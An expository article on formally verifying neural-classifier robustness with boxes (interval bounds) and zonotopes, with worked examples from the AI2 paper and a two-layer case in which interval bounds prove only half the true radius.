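# Boxes and zonotopes for proving that a neural classifier resists small input changes

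## What is to be proved, and how a box or a zonotope proves it

A neural classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, scores each class it can choose from, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary images can still go wrong when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels. The altered image is usually called an adversarial example. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove, for a given network and input, that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer. Many of its methods enclose all the changed inputs in a simple geometric shape, carry that shape through the network layer by layer, and check where it ends up. Two such shapes are the box, which takes less computation, and the zonotope, which usually gives a tighter result.

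These classifiers alternate affine layers with activation functions. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of constants $b$. (The convolutional layers in image networks are also affine, with many weights equal to zero or to one another.) An activation function then acts on each entry separately. A very common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of each vector is the value of one neuron. The last affine layer produces the class scores and has no ReLU after it.

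### Local robustness

Let $x_0$ be an input that the network correctly assigns to class $t$, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation radius. (Most papers write $\varepsilon$ for the radius, but the noise symbols below need that letter.) Each coordinate may move up or down by at most $\delta$, independently of the others, so the allowed inputs fill a cube centred on $x_0$. Mathematicians call this cube an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ distance between two vectors is the largest difference between matching coordinates. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if it assigns class $t$ to every point of the ball. Let $s_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$. The margin over a rival class $k$ is $s_t(x) - s_k(x)$, and local robustness means that this margin is positive for every rival and every $x$ in the ball.

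The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on the ball. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten 7 whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a radius of 0.2, the ball includes every version of the image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.2. It excludes the same 7 with one small bright dot added to the black background, although a person would still read that as a 7. A radius of 1 would include the image with the dot, but also the all-black and all-white images, which are not 7s.

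There are too many allowed inputs to test the network on each one. *AI2* gives the example of an image of the digit 8 in which only 84 bright pixels may change, each increasing by at most 0.085. With pixels stored as 64-bit numbers, this allows more than $10^{1154}$ different images, so a million successful tests would leave almost all of them unchecked.

A directed search does better than random trials, but it can also miss inputs that the network misclassifies. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, starts somewhere in the ball and moves step by step in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a case in which the network still classified the worst image this attack found as an "eight", after 200 steps and ten random restarts with a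 radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found an allowed image that the network classified as a "two".

Exhaustive methods translate the network into constraints and pass these to a solver, which either finds a counterexample or shows that there is none. But Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that current verifiers usually give up exactness to handle large networks.

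### Sets in place of single inputs

Computing with whole sets avoids the counting problem. Cousot and Cousot published the general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977 for analysing computer programs, and a feed-forward network is an unusually simple program, with its layers in a fixed order and no loops.

Ideally one would compute the exact set of score vectors that the network produces from the ball. That set is generally non-convex and can have far too many pieces to write down. So a verifier keeps to one family of shapes that are easy to store. For each layer $f$ it has a rule $f^{\#}$ that turns a shape $S$ into another shape of the same family, large enough to contain everything the layer can output:

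$$f(S) \subseteq f^{\#}(S).$$

The new shape is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the layer can produce from $S$, and possibly others. Applying the rules layer by layer preserves this containment, since each layer starts from a shape that contains all the outputs of the previous layer. One pass through the network therefore covers infinitely many inputs. If every margin is positive throughout the final shape, the network is robust on the whole ball.

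A method with this containment property is sound, meaning that whenever it reports a proof, the network is robust on the given ball of inputs. It is also incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust. If the final shape contains a point at which a rival class wins, either some input in the ball produces that point and the network is not robust, or the approximation added the point and no input in the ball produces it. The check cannot distinguish these cases, so a failed proof with a box or a zonotope does not show that the network lacks robustness.

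Soundness in this sense assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, and rounding in the wrong direction could leave a true value outside the computed bounds. An implementation can guard against this by counting rounding errors as further uncertainty. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot do this in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* by computing an upper bound on the error of each coefficient and adding the total to the result.

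### The box

A box records only a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for each neuron. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, running from $x_0 - \delta$ to $x_0 + \delta$ in every coordinate, so the analysis starts with no points outside the ball.

For an affine layer it is handier to describe the box by its centre $c = (l+u)/2$ and its radius $r = (u-l)/2$, both of them vectors. The rule, in the form that Gowal and colleagues use, is

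$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The first half is just the layer applied to the centre. For the second half, look at one output neuron $i$. Moving input $j$ by its full radius moves the output by $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$, one way or the other. In the worst case all the inputs move in whichever direction pushes the output up, and the shifts add to $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,r_j$.

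Suppose $x_1$ lies in [0, 2] and $x_2$ in [1, 3], so the box has centre (1, 2) and radius (1, 1). The neuron $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ then has centre 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and radius 3 + 2 = 5, so its range is [−5, 5]. It takes the value 5 at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and the value −5 at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 3$, so both bounds are exact.

For ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both bounds, so [−5, 5] becomes [0, 5]. This works because ReLU never decreases, so the smallest and largest inputs give the smallest and largest outputs. The same rule works for any increasing activation function.

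For a single neuron whose inputs fill a box, these rules give the exact range. But a box does not represent how the values of different neurons depend on each other. One neuron may reach its maximum only when another is at its minimum, but the rule for the next layer allows both to be at their maximum together. Albarghouthi illustrates this with the set of points $(x, x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1. They form a diagonal line, and the smallest box around that line is the whole unit square.

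The shortest calculation in which this makes the bounds too wide is $x - x$, for $x$ anywhere in [−1, 1]. As a network, the first layer copies $x$ into two neurons and the second subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. The box gives each neuron the range [−1, 1], so their difference ranges from −1 − 1 to 1 + 1, or [−2, 2], because the bounds don't record that the two neurons hold the same number. In *Affine Arithmetic*, de Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002) call this the dependency problem. Any surplus width passes into the next layer as if it were real uncertainty, so the error can compound with depth.

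### The zonotope

A zonotope avoids the problem by keeping a formula for each neuron in place of two bounds. The formula is an affine form,

$$x_i = c_i + g_{i1}\varepsilon_1 + g_{i2}\varepsilon_2 + \dots + g_{im}\varepsilon_m.$$

Here $c_i$ is the centre, the coefficients $g_{ij}$ are known numbers, and the noise symbols $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_m$ are variables, each known only to lie between −1 and 1. Each symbol represents a separate source of uncertainty. Goubault and Putot (2009) explain in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* that two quantities that share a symbol are correlated. The zonotope's entire advantage over the box comes from this sharing.

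Each choice of values for the symbols gives one point, with one coordinate per neuron, and all the choices together give the zonotope. It is a convex body with flat faces, symmetric about its centre. With two neurons and two symbols it is typically a parallelogram, and a third symbol can add another pair of parallel sides. A box is the special case in which every neuron has its own symbol. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, so it is also a zonotope. Its coordinate $i$ is the original pixel value plus $\delta\varepsilon_i$, and Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) set up their input this way in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*.

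To read off the range of a neuron, set each symbol to 1 where its coefficient is positive and to −1 where it is negative. That gives the maximum, and the opposite choice gives the minimum. The range is the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients, $c_i \pm \sum_j |g_{ij}|$. Goubault and Putot use this pair as an example (the letters $p$ and $q$ replace theirs):

$$p = 20 - 4\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_3 + 3\varepsilon_4, \qquad q = 10 - 2\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_4.$$

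The absolute values of the coefficients of $p$ add up to 9, and those of $q$ to 4, so $p$ lies in [11, 29] and $q$ in [6, 14]. Changing $\varepsilon_1$ moves $p$ and $q$ in the same direction, while changing $\varepsilon_4$ moves them in opposite directions. A box would keep the two ranges but not this information about how $p$ and $q$ vary together.

Affine layers cause a zonotope no loss. Collect the centres into a vector $c$ and the coefficients into a matrix $G$, so that $x = c + G\varepsilon$. Then

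$$W(c + G\varepsilon) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)\varepsilon.$$

The result is again a list of affine forms in the same symbols. Each choice of values for the symbols gives exactly the layer's output for the corresponding input, so the result contains no surplus points. In the calculation of $x - x$, both copies of the input are $\varepsilon_1$, so the difference is $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_1 = 0$, the true answer.

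Two consecutive affine layers, with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no ReLU between them, show the general pattern. For an input ball of radius $\delta$, the box's output radii are $\delta$ times the row sums of $|W_2|\,|W_1|$, while the zonotope's are $\delta$ times the row sums of $|W_2 W_1|$. The box takes absolute values before multiplying, so all the paths from an input to an output add up, whereas the zonotope multiplies first, which lets paths of opposite sign cancel. After the first layer alone, both give each neuron the same range, with radii equal to $\delta$ times the row sums of $|W_1|$. The zonotope can give tighter ranges only when a later step recombines neurons that depend on the same inputs.

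To apply a ReLU, the verifier first computes the range $[l, u]$ of its input from the affine form. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU leaves the form unchanged. If $u \le 0$, the output is 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable: the computed range allows it to be on or off, and no affine form in the existing noise symbols represents the output exactly. The zonotope must then approximate the output, normally by adding a new noise symbol. Rounding aside, a zonotope loses precision in a ReLU network only at unstable neurons. If every neuron is stable, the network acts on the ball as a single affine function, and the zonotope gives the exact range of every margin.

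### Checking the margin

At the last layer, the verifier must check whether class $t$ has the highest score everywhere in the final shape. For each other class $k$, it computes a lower bound on the margin $s_t - s_k$, and the proof succeeds if all these bounds are positive.

With boxes, the direct way is to take the lower bound of the correct score minus the upper bound of the rival score. Let $p$ above be the score of the correct class and $q$ that of its rival. The box gets 11 − 14 = −3 and the proof fails. With the zonotope, the verifier subtracts the affine forms before it reads off any range:

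$$p - q = 10 - 2\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2 + 2\varepsilon_3 + 4\varepsilon_4.$$

The absolute coefficients add up to 9, so the margin lies in [1, 19] and the proof succeeds. The two scores have the same ranges in both calculations. These ranges overlap, which makes the direct box check fail but does not prevent a zonotope from proving the result.

Boxes can do better than the direct check. Gowal and colleagues note that the margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so one can merge the subtraction with the final weights and bound the margin in a single step. Suppose one hidden neuron $h$ lies in [0, 2], the correct class scores $2h + 1$ and the rival scores $h$. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 5] and [0, 2], so the margin is at least −1. Merging first gives the margin $h + 1$, which is at least 1. Merging doesn't tighten a zonotope's bound, because its affine rule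 is already exact. For a box, merging recovers the cancellations in the last layer but not those lost in earlier layers.

### Storage and time

A box stores two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope stores a centre and one coefficient per noise symbol for each neuron. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so an ℓ∞ ball around one image starts with 784 symbols. A layer of 100 neurons then takes 200 numbers as a box and up to 78,500 as a zonotope, before any unstable neuron has added a symbol. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels starts with 3,072 symbols.

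The zonotope's extra storage also means extra computation. For each affine layer, the box needs one multiplication by $W$ and one by $|W|$, and Gowal and colleagues put the total computation at about two ordinary runs of the network. The zonotope needs the product $WG$, which takes one multiplication by $W$ for every symbol, plus one for the centre. In the MNIST example, that is 785 multiplications, compared with two for the box. Parallel hardware shortens the running time, but the coefficients still have to fit in memory, and their number grows with every unstable neuron. Some verifiers therefore limit the number of symbols during the analysis, which saves time but, as Albarghouthi notes, loses precision.

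### Where the two shapes came from

Both shapes are much older than their use on neural networks. Interval arithmetic, which is calculation with boxes, took its modern form in Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, and its main purpose was to keep track of rounding and measurement errors. Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in *Affine Arithmetic* (1993) to remedy the dependency problem. They acknowledged that it was more complex and needed more computation, but expected the accuracy to justify this in many applications. Albarghouthi credits Girard with first using zonotopes in verification, in 2005, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Goubault and Putot defined a zonotope domain for program analysis in papers of 2006 and 2008, and an early version went into the industrial analyser Fluctuat. In 2009 they and Ghorbal published an implementation, Taylor1+,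 for the public library Apron. One of their tests ran five steps of an iteration that computes the square root of a number between 16 and 20, where the exact roots run from 4 to about 4.47. Boxes gave [0.51, 8.44] in a tenth of a millisecond and zonotopes gave [3.97, 4.51] in about one millisecond, while general polyhedra, a richer family of shapes, took 310 seconds to reach [2.22, 6.56]. In 2018 Gehr and colleagues used Apron's boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra to build AI2, the first verifier to carry zonotopes through neural networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) introduces the zonotope method as a well-established technique for local properties.

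## The example from the AI2 paper: four points and one layer

Gehr and colleagues explain AI2 with an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes two numbers, applies one affine layer,

$$y_1 = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

and then replaces each value by its ReLU. The results are the scores of class 1 and class 2. (The classifiers described above have no ReLU after their scores, but this one does.) The allowed inputs are four separate points instead of a ball:

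| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | After the affine step | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

We can check four inputs without a verifier, and the table already gives the right answers. This makes it easy to see which points each shape adds and how those points affect the proof.

### Three shapes around the inputs

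The smallest box around the inputs lets $x_1$ run from 0 to 2 and $x_2$ from 1 to 3. The zonotope in the paper is

$$x_1 = 1 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_2, \qquad x_2 = 2 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_3.$$

In each formula, the absolute values of the $\varepsilon$ coefficients add up to 1, so each coordinate has the same range as in the box. The zonotope is smaller because the two formulas share $\varepsilon_1$. Subtracting them gives $x_2 - x_1 = 1 - 0.5\varepsilon_2 + 0.5\varepsilon_3$, which lies between 0 and 2. This restriction cuts two opposite corners off the square and leaves a hexagon.

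The third shape is a polyhedron, which is any convex region defined by linear inequalities. Here the four inequalities $x_2 \le 2x_1 + 1$, $x_2 \le 4 - x_1$, $x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_2 \ge x_1$ define the quadrilateral whose corners are the four inputs. This is the smallest convex shape that contains them.

Gehr and colleagues compare the shapes by counting the points with whole-number coordinates in each. The box contains nine, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) reuses the example and lists the zonotope's seven points, which leaves (2, 1) and (0, 3) as the two that only the box contains.

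Unlike the polyhedron, the zonotope contains the points (0, 2) and (2, 3), because it is symmetric about its centre, (1, 2). The point opposite (2, 2) is (0, 2), and the point opposite (0, 1) is (2, 3).

### A bound on $y_1$ before the ReLU

The first property to prove is that $y_1 \ge -2$ immediately after the affine step. This is true because the smallest value $y_1$ actually takes is −1.

In the box, $y_1$ is smallest at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 3$ and largest at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$. That gives the range [−3, 3], and the proof fails. For the zonotope, the verifier substitutes the two formulas:

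$$y_1 = 2(1 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_2) - (2 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_3) = 0.5\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - 0.5\varepsilon_3.$$

The symbol $\varepsilon_1$ has coefficient 1 through $x_1$ and −0.5 through $x_2$, which sum to 0.5. If the two coordinates used separate symbols, these terms would add 1.5 to the radius instead of 0.5. This difference of 1 fully explains why the box's radius is 3 and the zonotope's is 2. The zonotope's range is [−2, 2], so the proof succeeds.

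The zonotope only just proves the property, with a lower bound of exactly −2. That value occurs at (0, 2), a point included only because a zonotope must be symmetric, so this zonotope could not prove $y_1 \ge -1.5$, which is also true. The polyhedron gives the exact range, [−1, 2], because an affine function on a polygon takes its extreme values at corners and all the corners here are real inputs.

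### Through the ReLU

The second property is that the network assigns the input to class 2, which Gehr and colleagues write as $y_2 \ge y_1$. This allows ties, and the two scores are equal on (1, 1) and (2, 2). The stricter test used elsewhere in this field requires a positive margin and would rightly fail on these inputs.

Since $y_2$ lies in [1, 3], its ReLU changes nothing. The other neuron is unstable, so AI2 splits the shape at $y_1 = 0$, applies to each part the affine function that ReLU equals there, and joins the results. This method works for any kind of shape that allows intersections and unions, at least approximately.

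After the affine step the zonotope is a hexagon with corners (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 3). A cut along $y_1 = 0$ leaves a pentagon on each side. A pentagon has no centre of symmetry, so neither piece is a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) point out in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* that there isn't even a best zonotope enclosing such an intersection.

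Gehr and colleagues keep the formulas but halve the range of $\varepsilon_2$, which runs from 0 to 1 for the part with $y_1 \ge 0$ and from −1 to 0 for the negative part. The first range gives a smaller hexagon, which covers the right-hand pentagon and an extra triangle that reaches left to (−1, 2).

Halving the range is sound, though not obviously so, because every point with $y_1 \ge 0$ that the old range produces also comes from values in the new range. The smaller hexagon therefore loses none of these points. For example, the new range excludes $\varepsilon_1 = 1$, $\varepsilon_2 = -0.5$ and $\varepsilon_3 = -1$, which produce the point (0.5, 2), but it allows $\varepsilon_1 = 0$, $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_3 = 0$, which produce the same point.

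ReLU leaves the positive part as it is. In the negative part it sets $y_1$ to 0, so only the formula for $y_2$ remains:

$$(0,\; 2 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_3).$$

This is the vertical segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). The last step is the join, a zonotope that contains both results. Gehr and colleagues note that joining zonotopes is in general only approximate, like cutting them, because the union need not be a zonotope. Here the join costs nothing, since the segment already lies inside the smaller hexagon. The final shape is therefore

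$$y_1 = 0.5\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - 0.5\varepsilon_3, \qquad y_2 = 2 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_3, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon_2 \le 1,$$

with the other two symbols between −1 and 1 as before. The margin of class 2 is

$$y_2 - y_1 = 2 + \varepsilon_3 - \varepsilon_2,$$

which is smallest at $\varepsilon_3 = -1$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1$, where it equals 0. It never falls below 0, and the second property is proved. As with $p$ and $q$ earlier, the separate ranges overlap ($y_1$ can be as high as 2 and $y_2$ as low as 1), but the shared $\varepsilon_1$ drops out of the difference.

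The result also doesn't depend on the halved range of $\varepsilon_2$. AI2 takes its way of cutting from Ghorbal and colleagues, whose method attaches the condition $y_1 \ge 0$ to the noise symbols. If the verifier stores that condition as one range per symbol, the condition doesn't narrow any range here, because with $\varepsilon_1 = 1$ and $\varepsilon_3 = -1$, $y_1$ equals $1 + \varepsilon_2$, which is non-negative for every allowed $\varepsilon_2$. Even with the full range of −1 to 1 for $\varepsilon_2$, the lower bound of $2 + \varepsilon_3 - \varepsilon_2$ is still 0.

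One statement remains out of reach. After the ReLU, $y_1 \ge 0$ is true for any input whatever, and yet the final zonotope contains (−1, 2). Keeping the two parts separate instead of joining them, which AI2 can also do, would not help, since the surplus triangle belongs to the positive part itself. The box proves $y_1 \ge 0$ immediately, because its ReLU rule turns [−3, 3] into [0, 3]. (DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues present in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, has a dedicated ReLU rule, and it too can lose to the box at an unstable neuron.)

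Taking all three shapes through the whole network gives these bounds:

| Shape | Area around the inputs | $y_1$ before ReLU | Lowest $y_2 - y_1$ after ReLU | Lowest $y_1$ after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 4 | [−3, 3] | −2 | 0 |
| Zonotope | 3 | [−2, 2] | 0 | −1 |
| Polyhedron | 2 | [−1, 2] | 0 | 0 |
| The four real points | – | −1 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The polyhedron proves everything, but Gehr and colleagues left polyhedra out of their measurements because the analysis took several days even on their smallest networks.

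### Where the box loses the proof

In this example, the proofs fail because the box contains extra inputs, not because of its rules for the affine layer and the ReLU. Two whole-number points are in the box only. The layer sends one of them, (2, 1), to (3, 1), so class 1 wins. The other, (0, 3), gives $y_1 = -3$. Both properties are therefore false for the set of inputs that the box describes, and a sound method cannot prove them for that set.

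A better method would therefore not help if it started from the same box. An exact solver would return (2, 1) as a counterexample to the second property. A zonotope analysis would also fail, because the box becomes $(1 + \varepsilon_1,\ 2 + \varepsilon_2)$, whose coordinates share no symbol, and $y_1$ becomes $2\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$, which again ranges over [−3, 3]. In all four inputs, $x_2$ is at least $x_1$ and at most $x_1 + 2$. Enclosing the inputs in a box loses this relation before the layer is applied.

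We can recover some of the lost precision by drawing the box around different variables. If we treat the three noise symbols as the inputs, each with its own range, and merge the formulas for $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the first layer, the box rule gives $y_1$ the range [−2, 2], which proves the first property. The rule still fails to prove the second, giving a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1, because it bounds $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately and ignores that both depend on $\varepsilon_1$. This second loss of precision happens inside the network and can occur even when the box describes the inputs exactly.

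### Images whose pixels change together

The four points were picked by hand, but some realistic changes to images have the same kind of pattern. The simplest is uniform brightening, in which every pixel changes by the same amount $b$. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) checked a prototype Airbus classifier against this change. If $b$ is between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, the possible images form a straight line segment. A zonotope describes this segment exactly with one noise symbol, by setting pixel $i$ to its original value plus $\beta\varepsilon_1$. The smallest box around the segment is the ℓ∞ ball of radius $\beta$, which also contains images with some pixels brighter and others darker.

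The difference can already be large at the first layer. Zhang and Wiklicky use a small edge-detecting filter that takes a square of four pixels, adds the two on the left and subtracts the two on the right. Uniform brightening doesn't change the filter's output, since the added and subtracted amounts cancel, and the zonotope correctly gives a change of zero. The box allows the left pixels to brighten while the right ones darken, so its bounds let the output move by up to $4\beta$ either way.

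Elboher and colleagues model contrast as one factor that multiplies every pixel's distance from a fixed grey level, so raising the contrast brightens pixels above that level and darkens those below. For any given image, these changes also form a line segment. They found the classifier considerably more vulnerable to independent pixel noise than to brightness or contrast. This affects the choice of shape. If the classifier's label for an image stays the same under every uniform brightening up to $\beta$ but not under every noise pattern of that size, no analysis that starts from the box can prove the brightening safe.

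Gehr and colleagues use a line for a different purpose, to compare defences, meaning ways of training a network to resist attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that computes one promising direction $\rho$ for a given image $x_0$ and takes a single step along it. Their region contains every image that a step of length up to $\delta$ can reach:

$$\{\, x_0 + t\rho \;:\; 0 \le t \le \delta \,\}.$$

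For each of 20 randomly selected MNIST images, the AI2 paper searched for the largest $\delta$ at which AI2, using zonotopes, could prove the whole line safe. The average was 0.026 for an ordinarily trained convolutional network. Two defences that add attack terms to the training loss raised the average only to 0.031 and 0.042. A third, which trains on the results of a multi-step attack, raised it to 0.209 and had the largest proved bound on every image.

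These proofs cover only one direction per image, so they are much weaker than proofs of local robustness at the same radius and don't rule out attacks in other directions. They do cover every step length along the line, including lengths between those a tester would try. All the runs used zonotopes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much precision a box would have lost.

Camera movement also changes many pixels through a few shared quantities, but the images no longer lie on a straight line. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera turns by up to 10 degrees. The pixel goes from black to white to grey. No single affine formula in the angle can reproduce this, so a zonotope can also only approximate it. Durand and colleagues bound each pixel from above and below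 by piecewise-linear functions of the camera's position and angle, which keeps the connection between pixels. They argue that a ball large enough to contain all the images loses that connection and gives bounds too loose to prove robustness. Gehr and colleagues suggest covering rotations and shifts with several zonotopes, which is feasible because so few quantities vary.

An ℓ2 ball limits the straight-line distance between images. This creates a looser kind of dependence between pixels, in which a large change to one leaves less room for changes to the others. Albarghouthi shows that neither boxes nor zonotopes can represent such a ball exactly. The corners of the smallest enclosing box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball allows, where n is the number of pixels. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, they are 28 times as far.

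None of this applies to the ℓ∞ ball, which is itself a box, so its zonotope starts with no shared symbols. The same is true of the brightening in Gehr and colleagues' main experiments. They let each bright pixel rise by its own amount, rather than brightening all of them uniformly, to cover cases such as a shadow over part of the image. When a zonotope beats a box on either set, the box must have lost information in the layers.

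## A two-layer classifier where the box proves half the true radius

Two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes are enough for the box to lose a proof on an ordinary ℓ∞ ball. The original input is (0, 0), and a perturbation radius of $\delta$ lets $x_1$ and $x_2$ each take any value in $[-\delta, \delta]$. The hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 3),$$

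and the margin of the correct class is $h_1 + h_2 - 3$. At the original input both neurons equal 3, so the margin is 3.

The smallest number that either ReLU can receive is $3 - 2\delta$. For $\delta$ below 1.5 this is positive, so both neurons stay on and the margin is

$$(x_1 + x_2 + 3) + (x_1 - x_2 + 3) - 3 = 2x_1 + 3.$$

The second input no longer appears in the margin. The margin is smallest at $x_1 = -\delta$, where it equals $3 - 2\delta$, which is positive for every $\delta$ below 1.5. The two classes tie at the input (−1.5, 0), and the rival class scores higher slightly further left, so the true radius is 1.5.

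For the zonotope, the verifier writes $x_1 = \delta\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = \delta\varepsilon_2$. Both neurons are stable, so their affine forms pass through the ReLUs unchanged:

$$h_1 = 3 + \delta\varepsilon_1 + \delta\varepsilon_2, \qquad h_2 = 3 + \delta\varepsilon_1 - \delta\varepsilon_2.$$

Adding the two neurons' expressions and subtracting 3 gives $3 + 2\delta\varepsilon_1$, whose lower bound, $3 - 2\delta$, is exact. The box gives each neuron the range $[3 - 2\delta,\ 3 + 2\delta]$ and adds the two lower bounds, so its lower bound on the margin is $2(3 - 2\delta) - 3 = 3 - 4\delta$. This is positive only for $\delta$ below 0.75.

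| $\delta$ | Range of $h_1$ and of $h_2$ | True smallest margin | Zonotope's lower bound | Box's lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | [2, 4] | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | [1, 5] | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.4 | [0.2, 5.8] | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.6 |

The constants of 3 inside the ReLUs keep the neurons on. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* works through a network with the same weights but without these constants, on inputs between 0 and 1. One neuron in that example is unstable, and the zonotope gives the output a range of [0, 3], although the true range is [0, 2].

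### Why the second input does not cancel

The ranges of $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the table are exact for both shapes. The box loses precision when its rule combines them. The first neuron reaches its minimum of $3 - 2\delta$ only at $x_1 = x_2 = -\delta$, and the second reaches the same minimum only at $x_1 = -\delta$, $x_2 = \delta$. No allowed input minimizes both, but the box's bound on the margin uses both minimums because the box doesn't record that the neurons share $x_2$ with opposite signs.

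This also explains why the box proves exactly half the radius. The only input that gives both neurons the value $3 - 2\delta$ is $(-2\delta, 0)$, which is twice as far from the origin as the edge of the ball. So the box can prove a radius of $\delta$ only if the network also gives the right answer at a distance of $2\delta$ in that direction.

In a plot of $h_1$ against $h_2$, the reachable points form a diamond centred on (3, 3). The box is the upright square around it and has twice the area. The false counterexample is the square's bottom left corner.

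An operation from Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, isolates the cause. To save computation in deep networks, they sometimes remove shared noise symbols and add the absolute values of their coefficients to a separate error term for each neuron. Doing this to both hidden neurons here gives

$$h_1 = 3 + 2\delta\eta_1, \qquad h_2 = 3 + 2\delta\eta_2,$$

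where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent variables between −1 and 1. Neither neuron's range has changed, but the lower bound on the margin has fallen from $3 - 2\delta$ to $3 - 4\delta$. Mirman and colleagues also have an operation in the other direction, which turns separate error terms into noise symbols that later layers can share. It can prevent further losses, but it can't restore the connection through $x_2$, because by then nothing in the stored numbers refers to $x_2$.

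### The general comparison

The earlier comparison of two consecutive affine layers, $|W_2 W_1|$ for the zonotope against $|W_2|\,|W_1|$ for the box, also holds with ReLUs between the layers, provided that every hidden neuron stays on. Input $j$ reaches output $i$ along one path through each hidden neuron $k$, with weight $W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}$. The true half-width of the output's range comes from adding these weights with their signs for each input and then taking absolute values. The box takes the absolute values first, so its half-width is never smaller:

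$$\delta \sum_j \Big|\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big| \;\le\; \delta \sum_j \sum_k |W^{(2)}_{ik}|\,|W^{(1)}_{kj}| .$$

In the example, the first neuron has weights 1 and 1, the second has 1 and −1, and the margin adds the two neurons, so

$$|W_2 W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries add up to 2 and 4, which are the coefficients of $\delta$ in the two lower bounds. (A neuron that is off throughout the ball contributes nothing, so one can delete its row from $W_1$ and its column from $W_2$ before multiplying.)

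Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that for any number of purely linear layers, the true range and the box range have the same centre and differ only in half-width. They call the ratio of the true half-width to the box's half-width the tightness, which is 1/2 here. As long as all neurons stay stable, tightness is also the fraction of the true radius that the box can prove, because both bounds start from the same margin at the centre and fall in proportion to $\delta$. Here that margin is 3, and the true bound reaches zero at $\delta = 3/2$ and the box's bound at $\delta = 3/4$.

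The two sides are equal only under a strict condition. For each input and output, the products $W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}$ must not include both positive and negative numbers as $k$ varies. In the example, $x_1$ passes this test with products of 1 and 1, while $x_2$ fails it with 1 and −1. Layers with no negative weights always pass, but such networks perform poorly. Mao and colleagues show how little freedom the condition leaves. If no weight is zero and the product $W_2 W_1$ has ten rows and ten columns, one can choose the signs of only 19 of its 100 entries, and these determine the rest. (Training with box bounds pushes a network towards this condition, at a cost in accuracy.)

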